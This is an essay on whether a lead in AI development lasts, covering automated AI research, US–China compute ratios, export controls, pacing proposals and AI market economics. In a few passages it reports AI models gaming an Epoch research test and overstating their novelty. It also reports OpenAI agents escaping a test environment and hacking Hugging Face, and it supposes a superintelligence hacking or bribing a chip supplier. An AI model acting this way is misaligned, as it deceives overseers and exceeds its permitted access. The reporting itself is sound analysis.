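Public scores give little support to the idea that Anthropic was pulling away. If it had made two years of progress in a year while OpenAI made one, it should have gained on OpenAI by a year of progress at the earlier pace, but in September 2026 it was about three weeks ahead. Counting unreleased models could reveal a larger lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate for Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR included the company's recent internal models.

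Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. He was arguing for all developers to slow down, which makes more sense if all of them have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to a different shared cause, reasoning models, which several developers had built within months of each other.

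Rivals and governments may learn about a change like this only months later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much help researchers get

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from this data that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A few months of rapid growth are a weak basis for such a forecast,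 especially if the last tasks to be automated are the hardest.

Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated from this that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

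The effect on researchers has to be much larger than the effect on overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
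3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's guess for the total by late 2026 is about ten times.

This is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report, though people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI would have to help more and more to sustain the doubled pace.

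The same arithmetic limits how much a leader gains from having slightly better AI tools than its rivals. If the leader and a rival have equal numbers of researchers and chips, but AI makes the leader's researchers ten times as productive and the rival's five times, the leader has twice as much effective labour. Its methods improve only about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as fast as the rival's.

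Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much better models raise research productivity. For progress to accelerate without more researchers or chips, each point gained on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure since coding agents appeared is about 9%, below that threshold but rising. The estimate is rough and based on how much help engineers report, and they don't rule out that the figure will cross the threshold soon.

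If each point raises research productivity by 9%, a developer five points ahead, about the American lead over China in September 2026, would have research 1.5 times as productive. If the leader also had an unreleased model another five points better, this would rise to 2.4 times. These figures assume that each developer uses only its own models. A follower that can buy the leader's public model for some of its work is at less of a disadvantage.

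### Engineering without new ideas

Tests of what AI can do without human help show less impressive results than Anthropic's figures. Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of time on AI chips and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

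On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and Epoch credited it with only 15% after adjusting for this. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. A company that relied on such results would have to pay people to check them.

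Newer models did better, probably because they had seen the human researchers' paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method. No model matched the original result, not even one that Epoch gave the paper to read. The test covers a single invention, so it can't measure how often models would succeed across AI research.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

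AI does better when it can measure success automatically. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search found a way to train a small language model in 19.7 minutes instead of 35.9. But models often ran out of useful ideas early in the search.

These results are compatible with a doubling of speed at Anthropic, because a company's researchers can choose the questions and judge the results while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

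This division of labour may help followers at least as much as the leader. Followers often know which results they want to reproduce, so they mainly need engineering, which they can rent or download models to do. In August 2026, for instance, the company Prime Intellect published the full records of an experiment in which models, some of them open-weight, searched for faster ways to train a small language model. But copying isn't automatic, as Epoch's test with the published method showed.

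The balance would shift towards the leader if its private models became good at finding new ideas. Epoch and Kirgis et al. tested models that outsiders could use, so their results can't rule this out.

### When a lead widens, holds or closes

Automated research can affect the capability gap and the lag differently.

| Condition | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers speed up at the same time | Holds | Shrinks |
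| The follower speeds up only when it reaches the leader's earlier level, r is at least 1, and little leaks | Widens | Holds |
| The same, but r is less than 1 | Widens, then closes | Holds |
| The leader also has an advantage that the follower doesn't gain by reaching the same level | Widens | Grows |
| Leaks speed up as much as research does | Holds or shrinks | Shrinks |
| Progress reaches a ceiling | Closes | Holds until the follower arrives |

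Automation lengthens the lag only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more chips, or secrets that the follower can't rediscover even with equally good AI researchers. The leader could also gain such an advantage by no longer releasing its best models, if followers had been using its public models for their research. Without a further advantage, the leader has only as long as its original lag to use any capability gap that opens up.

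Public data from 2026 don't show a widening gap so far. On Epoch's index, the gap between American and Chinese developers shrank between January and September 2026. It should have grown if American developers had doubled their pace in October 2025, when METR says the acceleration at Anthropic began, and Chinese developers had not. Chinese developers may have sped up too, with their own AI tools or through distillation. The acceleration may also have been smaller than METR thinks, or much of it may have gone into models that Anthropic had not yet released.

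## Whether more computing power preserves a lead, even if the leader slows down

A rival can copy a model or rediscover a method, but to match a leader's chips it has to buy or build its own. Parrack therefore argues that America's lasting advantage over China is computing power, which China would need years to match. American models are only a few months ahead. If Parrack is right, the United States could keep its lasting advantage under pacing, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed. China might catch up in capability, but the United States would still have far more chips.

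### From more chips to faster research

Parrack puts the American compute advantage over China at about 9 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, puts the ratio at about 7 to 1, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at 10 to 1.

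No single American company has all of the country's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that most of the world's AI compute is used outside the frontier labs. Parrack's compute ratio between a leading American company and a Chinese competitor is therefore only 3.5 to 1.

The advantage in research speed is smaller still, about 1.9, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It is close to the square root of the compute ratio:

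research speed ratio ≈ √3.5 ≈ 1.9

A different formula gives a similar result. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If the companies have equal labour, 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If AI systems did all the labour and the leader could also run 3.5 times as many of them, its research would be 3.5 times as fast under the same formula. Parrack therefore expects a compute advantage to matter more as AI takes over research.

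The leader could also use its extra chips for work other than research. If its models were no better than its rival's, it could match the rival's research speed with 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used 57% of its compute for research, twice as much as the rival uses, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast as the rival's.

### From spare chips to a larger workforce

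Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Suppose China had enough chips for 10 million AI workers and the United States had enough for 90 million. If China put half of its chips into research, it would have 5 million workers left for everything else. An American developer could match that research effort with chips for another 5 million, leaving 85 million American workers:

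(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

Parrack's figure of roughly 17 times as much compute for deployment assumes that only one American developer matches the whole Chinese effort. If five did so separately, the ratio would be 13, still larger than the original 9. Parrack suggests that the United States could then assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker and still have more workers for everything else.

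### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute while the United States can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes a strong case for this worry, arguing that a country needs enough chips in one place, no matter how many it has in total. It judged that China had enough to match training runs on about 100,000 chips, the size of xAI's cluster in Memphis, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000–500,000. But by 2030, a single frontier model might need millions.

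Parrack's ratios imply that a project that pooled all of China's chips would have more compute than the leading American company if the leading Chinese company has less than 29% of China's compute. But China would have no chips left for anything else. If China pooled half its chips, the United States could match the project with less than 6% of American compute. It could easily spare that much, though the chips might have to come from several companies. A government that collected chips for one developer would also make that developer more powerful at home.

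Export controls might also fail after the United States slows down. China would still need time to buy and install chips, so the American advantage in compute would shrink over years. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that the United States would still have three to five times as much compute as China in 2030 if it let Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies.

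Parrack also considers what would happen if the United States accidentally fell behind. It could use its larger research capacity to recover. If China were three months ahead and American research ran 1.9 times as fast, the United States would catch up in a little over three months. But China's better models would speed up Chinese research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by 9%. At that rate, a Chinese lead of about seven points, or about six months at 2026's pace of progress, would cancel the American advantage. The United States could therefore recover from a small mistake, but perhaps not from one it noticed six months late.

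### How firm the compute gap is

Export controls have leaked badly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Some difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. The paper values this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

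Chinese developers have also rented American chips in other countries, which the trade figures don't capture. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. According to Rhodium Group, the rule also requires licences for exports to five countries where diversion is likely and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

The rule could hurt Chinese developers soon. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If a model is four months behind at release and no other Chinese developer releases a better one, China's lag grows to 10 months after six months and 16 months after a year.

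The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American companies are restricting distillation at the same time. If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the chip restrictions or the distillation restrictions caused it.

China's own factories can't yet replace the missing chips, as the 4% estimate for Huawei that Anthropic cites suggests. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gets fewer usable chips from each wafer than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, and that SMIC's chips perform worse. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The AI Futures Project expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, which the project considers the most important years for an intelligence explosion.

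Rhodium Group estimates how the national compute ratio could change by 2030 under looser or stricter American controls. The last column of the table applies the square-root rule to the ratio between leading companies, assuming that it changes in proportion to the national ratio. The starting values are 3.5 for the company ratio and Rhodium's present estimate of about 6 for the national ratio.

| American controls | Growth in Chinese chip output | US–China compute ratio in 2030 | Leading US company's research speed advantage |
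|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Strong | 3 | 1.3 times |
| Looser | Weak | 5 | 1.7 times |
| Stricter | Strong | 5 | 1.7 times |
| Stricter | Weak | 17 | 3.1 times |

Critics of export controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to make its own chips. Chinese analysts cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) also expect a faster shift to domestic chips. If strict controls caused strong Chinese growth and loose ones prevented it, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 either way. But Rhodium expects strict controls to raise the ratio to 12 in 2027, compared with 7 under looser controls, so they would still help the United States sooner. Strict controls are therefore more useful if the decisive period comes soon than if it comes in the 2030s.

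### Progress from better methods

If American research were 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese developer working alone would fall almost six months further behind every year. But on Epoch's index, the Chinese lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and was between four and seven months in the summer of 2026. The American think tank CNAS (2025) had expected the gap to widen if technical trends continued and controls increasingly held China back. Either the compute advantage has produced less research than Parrack's figures imply, or Chinese developers have made up the difference by other means, such as copying.

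In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If better methods produced most of the gains, much of Anthropic's lead consists of knowledge that competitors could copy, for example by hiring a departing employee.

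Many developers could carry out a training run of that size. Running at 40% of their top speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would complete 10^26 operations in about a month. According to CSIS, China has had access to at least that many chips. Anthropic's largest models may have needed more computing power, however. In a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having exceeded 10^26 operations.

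A developer can make a model more capable without improving its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The later models improved through reinforcement learning, which also takes compute.

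When everyone can use better methods, a compute advantage buys less time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate, for pretraining alone, was threefold. If a follower's compute stays constant and it gets every new method immediately, it can match a model the leader has just trained after:

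months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

| Yearly efficiency gain | Follower has 3.5 times less compute | Follower has 9 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 14 months | 24 months |
| 16-fold | 5 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 4 months | 6 months |

The observed Chinese lag fits the two faster rates better, which shows how an American company can have several times as much compute and still be only a few months ahead. This doesn't prove that methods are leaking, because Chinese developers could have invented their own or used distillation.

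Kaplan also thinks that compute may be the most important resource for AI research. The two claims are compatible because the operations used in a final training run don't include the experiments that led to its methods. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Anthropic hasn't published how much compute its researchers use, so this estimate relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do.

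Some methods also work better for a developer with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls an innovation scale-dependent if its benefit grows with the amount of training compute. The transformer is a well-studied example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that it was about 6 times as efficient as the previous leading design at 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. If that advantage kept growing at the same rate at larger scales, a follower with 3.5 times less compute than the leader would still get about two-thirds of the benefit. A Chinese company with less compute would therefore still gain a great deal from stealing an American company's methods, though somewhat less than the company that invented them.

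### Spending a lead on safety

In late 2026, a debate about pacing AI development raised the question of how much of their lead American developers thought they could give up. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei cited the incident and the faster pace of AI research as reasons to slow down. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. He also thought coordinated pacing could provide this time without the United States losing its lead.

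One or two years is much longer than the American lead. Amodei's plan therefore requires China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips and access to American models. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. As Rhodium Group describes the reasoning, if AI that improves itself is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit, the United States can accept that limit only if something also slows China.

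At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that included a 60–90-day waiting period before using better models in AI research. He still opposed stopping AI development, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day waiting period and delay a pretraining run by six weeks.

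Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day. He welcomed the waiting periods but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead was "nowhere near that long". His group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the one in *AI 2040*. It would want research to resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while the United States tried to slow China.

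Lifland's estimates show how much of the lead each measure would use if China's progress didn't change:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

With a five-month lead, the United States could follow the longer waiting period and still automate AI research three months before China, but most or all of the lead might be gone by the time AI could do nearly all office work. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because the company would continue its other research.

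Other methods limit research more directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models. This would put Parrack's argument into practice, since American companies would keep using their larger number of chips to serve customers while their research stopped, but it would not stop Chinese research.

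Parrack adds that slowing down may lose less time than it seems, because accidents also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, and Parrack considers the American research lead unreliable without that protection.

### How fast a follower moves when the leader slows

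Parrack, Amodei and Lifland make different assumptions about how fast China would advance. Parrack assumes that China's speed depends mainly on its compute, so China would continue at its own slower pace and the United States could match that pace with a fraction of American chips. Amodei relies on coordination and export controls to slow China down. Lifland compares a lead of months with a necessary slowdown of years, which makes sense only if China would keep advancing unless a deal or American interference stopped it.

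A slowdown in the United States might also slow China. *America First* argues that pacing American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere too, if their developers depend heavily on American progress. The effect on China would depend partly on how much of its capability derives from American models rather than its own work.

The table shows how long a six-month lead would last at different Chinese speeds. The 53% row uses Parrack's ratio, since a developer whose rival is 1.9 times as fast moves at 53% of the rival's speed. The other rows are illustrative. Every row assumes constant speeds, an assumption that would fail if either side automated its research.

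| China's speed, as a share of normal American speed | Lead lasts if the US slows to half speed | Lead lasts if the US stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 53% | 19 years | 11 months |
| 25% | The lead grows | 2 years |

On Parrack's figures, the United States could slow to half speed and keep its lead in capability for 19 years, but it would lose that lead if it stopped for even a year. If making AI safe requires halting research for many years, as the AI Futures Project fears it might, the United States would need a deal with China in every case. The 19-year figure also depends heavily on China moving at 53% of normal American speed. At 60%, the lead would last five years.

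No leading country has deliberately slowed down for long enough to test these assumptions. OpenAI's delays in 2026 are a poor test because Anthropic and Google kept releasing better models that Chinese developers could learn from.

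## Turning a lead into economic dominance

A capability lead can make its holder rich, but the money adds to lasting power only if it keeps coming after rivals catch up, or if the holder spends it on something rivals can't copy. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $105 billion a year by August 2026. That is roughly a thousandth of the world economy, but 3.5 times their rate in January. If their revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it shows that growth must either slow within a few years or transform the economy.

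### Reinvesting revenue in chips

A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute to help build the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

This process takes years to produce a large advantage, because developers have to commit to data centres long before they can use them. It also didn't protect the first company to benefit from it. At the start of 2025, OpenAI earned about five times as much as Anthropic. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic was reportedly earning $65 billion a year and OpenAI a little over $40 billion. (Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated by comparison. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the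 full price and OpenAI counts only its own share.)

Rivals can also buy chips with money from elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Chinese developers have less revenue to reinvest. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

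### Keeping customers

If customers can't easily leave, a company could keep its revenue for years after losing its technical lead. Customers do seem reluctant to switch. In a mid-2025 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, only 11% of teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same one (National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*). Yet Menlo's own figures, from that survey, from an earlier report quoted by Willison (2024) and from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), show market shares changing quickly:

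| Share of the business market | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | not given |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | not given |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| 2025 (spending only) | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| September 2026 (spending only) | 31% | 55% | 9% |

Both findings can be true because the market was growing so fast. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026, so the previous year's spending equalled only 19% of the new total. Even if every customer had kept spending the same amount with its old supplier, a rival could have won most of the market from new spending alone. Loyal customers will be worth more to a supplier once growth slows.

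Menlo's figures need some caution because it has invested in Anthropic. A survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of business spending on models at 56% (The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*). Each investor found the company it backs ahead, but both found Anthropic gaining. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn 89% of the revenue of 34 top AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*. So far, the large companies have been much better at keeping small ones out than any one of them has been at staying in first place.

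When businesses do switch, 61% give performance as the reason and 36% give price (heise, *Changing of the guard*). Switching may become harder as businesses build their software around one developer's platform for AI agents. In August 2026, 52 of the 75 businesses using OpenAI's agent platform called it their main one, compared with 17 of the 45 using Anthropic's (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The samples are small, but OpenAI's customers may be less likely to switch than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic earns more.

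Most of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. The company offers discounts for multiyear contracts, but in June 2026 it had only $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than two months of sales at the rate it reached in the third quarter. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described switching costs as something Anthropic still had to create.

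### Data, scarce chips and private use

A developer with more customers sees more real tasks and can learn from which answers those customers accept. This advantage can build up within months, but it may not last much longer. Menlo Ventures reports that traffic from AI agents on the model marketplace OpenRouter has grown 37-fold since early February 2026. If that growth was steady, more than half of the traffic dates from the last two months, so a rival that became popular today could soon have more records of agents' tasks than the old leader. Customers may also refuse to let a developer keep their data. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists data retention among the problems behind Anthropic's weak third quarter.

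Buying most of the world's AI chips would give a developer a more lasting advantage, because rivals couldn't build competitive models even if they knew how. No developer is close to doing this. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and all the leading American developers together probably used less than half (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*).

Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Most of the cloud commitments are to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Some of these suppliers build competing models and could give their own developers priority when the contracts end. Anthropic must also pay much of the money even if its customers use little computing, so commitments meant to secure its lead could become a burden if a rival overtook it.

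A developer could also use its best model to compete with its customers instead of selling it to them. Coding shows how quickly developers can win a software market. In one year, annual sales of the frontier developers' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion, and their market share rose from under a quarter to about 70%. Those agents mostly run on models that other companies can also buy. A developer that kept a much better model to itself might be able to do the same in consulting, entertainment or drug design, though new drugs would still need trials. It would lose the income from selling that model, and its advantage would disappear once a rival sold a comparable one to everyone else.

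### Prices after rivals catch up

The blog post *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites two estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling, one of about 10-fold a year and the other of 13-fold. At these rates, a new model's abilities sell for about a third of their original price after six months. Part of the fall comes from more efficient computing rather than competition. Nicolas concludes that individual models are commodities but that the company which stays ahead can keep charging for the newest one. If so, a six-month lead would be valuable for as long as the company kept renewing it, and for about six months afterwards.

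Open-weight models push prices down further. The Chinese news report by 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives more of Menlo's figures. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, about a third of the price a year earlier, compared with about $0.70 for closed ones. They handle 19% of American businesses' AI use but receive only 4% of the spending, which is almost exactly what the price difference implies:

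(0.19 × $0.13) ÷ (0.19 × $0.13 + 0.81 × $0.70) ≈ 4%

Chinese models account for 89% of that 4%, and Moonshot's Kimi alone accounts for 61%. Chinese developers have therefore taken a good deal of work from the leading American companies without earning much. If the same businesses had bought the same amount from closed developers at $0.70, those developers' sales would have been 23% higher, although many buyers would probably have used less.

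Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models can limit what the leaders charge without winning much of the market. Meta, for example, released a frontier model in October and gave away a different strong model three days later. New competitors can also come from unexpected places. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of use on OpenRouter, according to Gul.

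Spending can shift between the leaders just as suddenly. On 30 November 2026, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year (EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026)). This was one day on one marketplace, but Google had seemed far behind in Menlo's survey two months earlier.

### What investors expected from Anthropic

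Anthropic had a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. That was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors probably wouldn't have paid so much if they had expected its profits to vanish as soon as a rival matched its current model. But they didn't need to believe that Anthropic would stay ahead, since they may have expected the market to become large enough for several companies to prosper, or been willing to bet on a small chance of enormous profits.

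Anthropic's results suggest that its revenue depends on continuing to improve its models. Its sales grew 45% in the third quarter, a rate that would more than quadruple them in a year. This was still a clear slowdown, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so its warnings aren't forecasts. But Anthropic would have less need of such a plan if it could rely on its existing customers.

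Anthropic's IPO gave outside investors a share of any future profits but little control. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

### How one country could outgrow the others

Nothing in these markets comes close to world dominance, but the AI in them still depends on human workers. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what might happen once AI and robots can do all work. A country that could then produce more than 99% of world output might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

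Today, countries double their output roughly every 30 years, and those that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. With full automation, a country could invest its output in more robots and AI workers, which would produce more output to invest. Davidson therefore expects growth to keep accelerating, although most economists don't expect AI to speed it up much. The model's equation is:

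Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets the overall speed of growth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and a larger economy starts with faster growth. Suppose one country produces 60% of world output, the rest of the world produces 40%, and they don't trade with or copy each other. By the time the leader's output has grown 16-fold, the rest of the world's has grown less than threefold, and the leader's share has reached 90%.

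The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if all other countries traded with each other, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share alone through its lead in AI. Parrack points out that it could run far more AI workers than China. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise to about 70%.

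### From a quarter of world output to 90%

A simpler calculation with constant growth shows how much the leader would have to grow to dominate the world economy. If the leader produces 25 units and the rest of the world 75, a 90% share requires nine times the others' output. If the others' output doesn't grow, the leader needs 675 units, which is 27 times its starting output, or about 4.8 doublings.

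If the others grow at half the leader's rate, they double once for every two times the leader does. The leader then needs 9.5 doublings. In general:

doublings needed = 4.75 ÷ (1 − others' growth rate as a share of the leader's)

If the others grow at 90% of the leader's rate, the answer is 48 doublings. The last column of the table gives the leader's share if only the leader grows for the first six months and everyone then grows at the same speed.

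| Leader's output doubles every | Time to 90% if others stand still | Time to 90% if others grow at half the rate | Share after a six-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14 years | 29 years | 27% |
| 1 year | 4.8 years | 9.5 years | 32% |
| 3 months | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 57% |
| 1 month | 4.8 months | 9.5 months | 96% |

The leader would have to double its output at least every 3.8 months to reach half of world output within six months. If doubling took a year, the leader would need a 19-month head start, far longer than any lead measured in 2026.

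### Copying, suppliers and retaliation

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology and so grow faster. After the Second World War, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies. The leader could try to prevent this, but its companies would want to sell abroad, where most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are. If American AI systems showed German workers how to build robots in German factories, those robots would be in Germany, and the next generation they built might be there too.

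The American government would have to block many of these sales and accept slower growth at home. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group seized power and wanted to dominate the world, or if the United States and its allies united against authoritarian countries. Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread without such an effort, and is unsure whether even a determined government could stop it.

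In a LessWrong discussion, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo disagreed because he still expected copying to speed up much less than research. He thought a new product would be obsolete by the time human engineers had taken it apart and copied it. Davidson replied that AI could speed up copying as much as inventing, especially if competing American companies sold their AI systems to German firms. Kokotajlo accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but expected the leader to keep its best systems and sell only the second-best.

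They also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson thought that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could demand a large share of the profits, since it could wait six months and deal with the next AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent system could get around ASML by hacking it, buying it or bribing its employees. Davidson's paper also considers a complete break in trade. If the break temporarily cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and might recover quickly.

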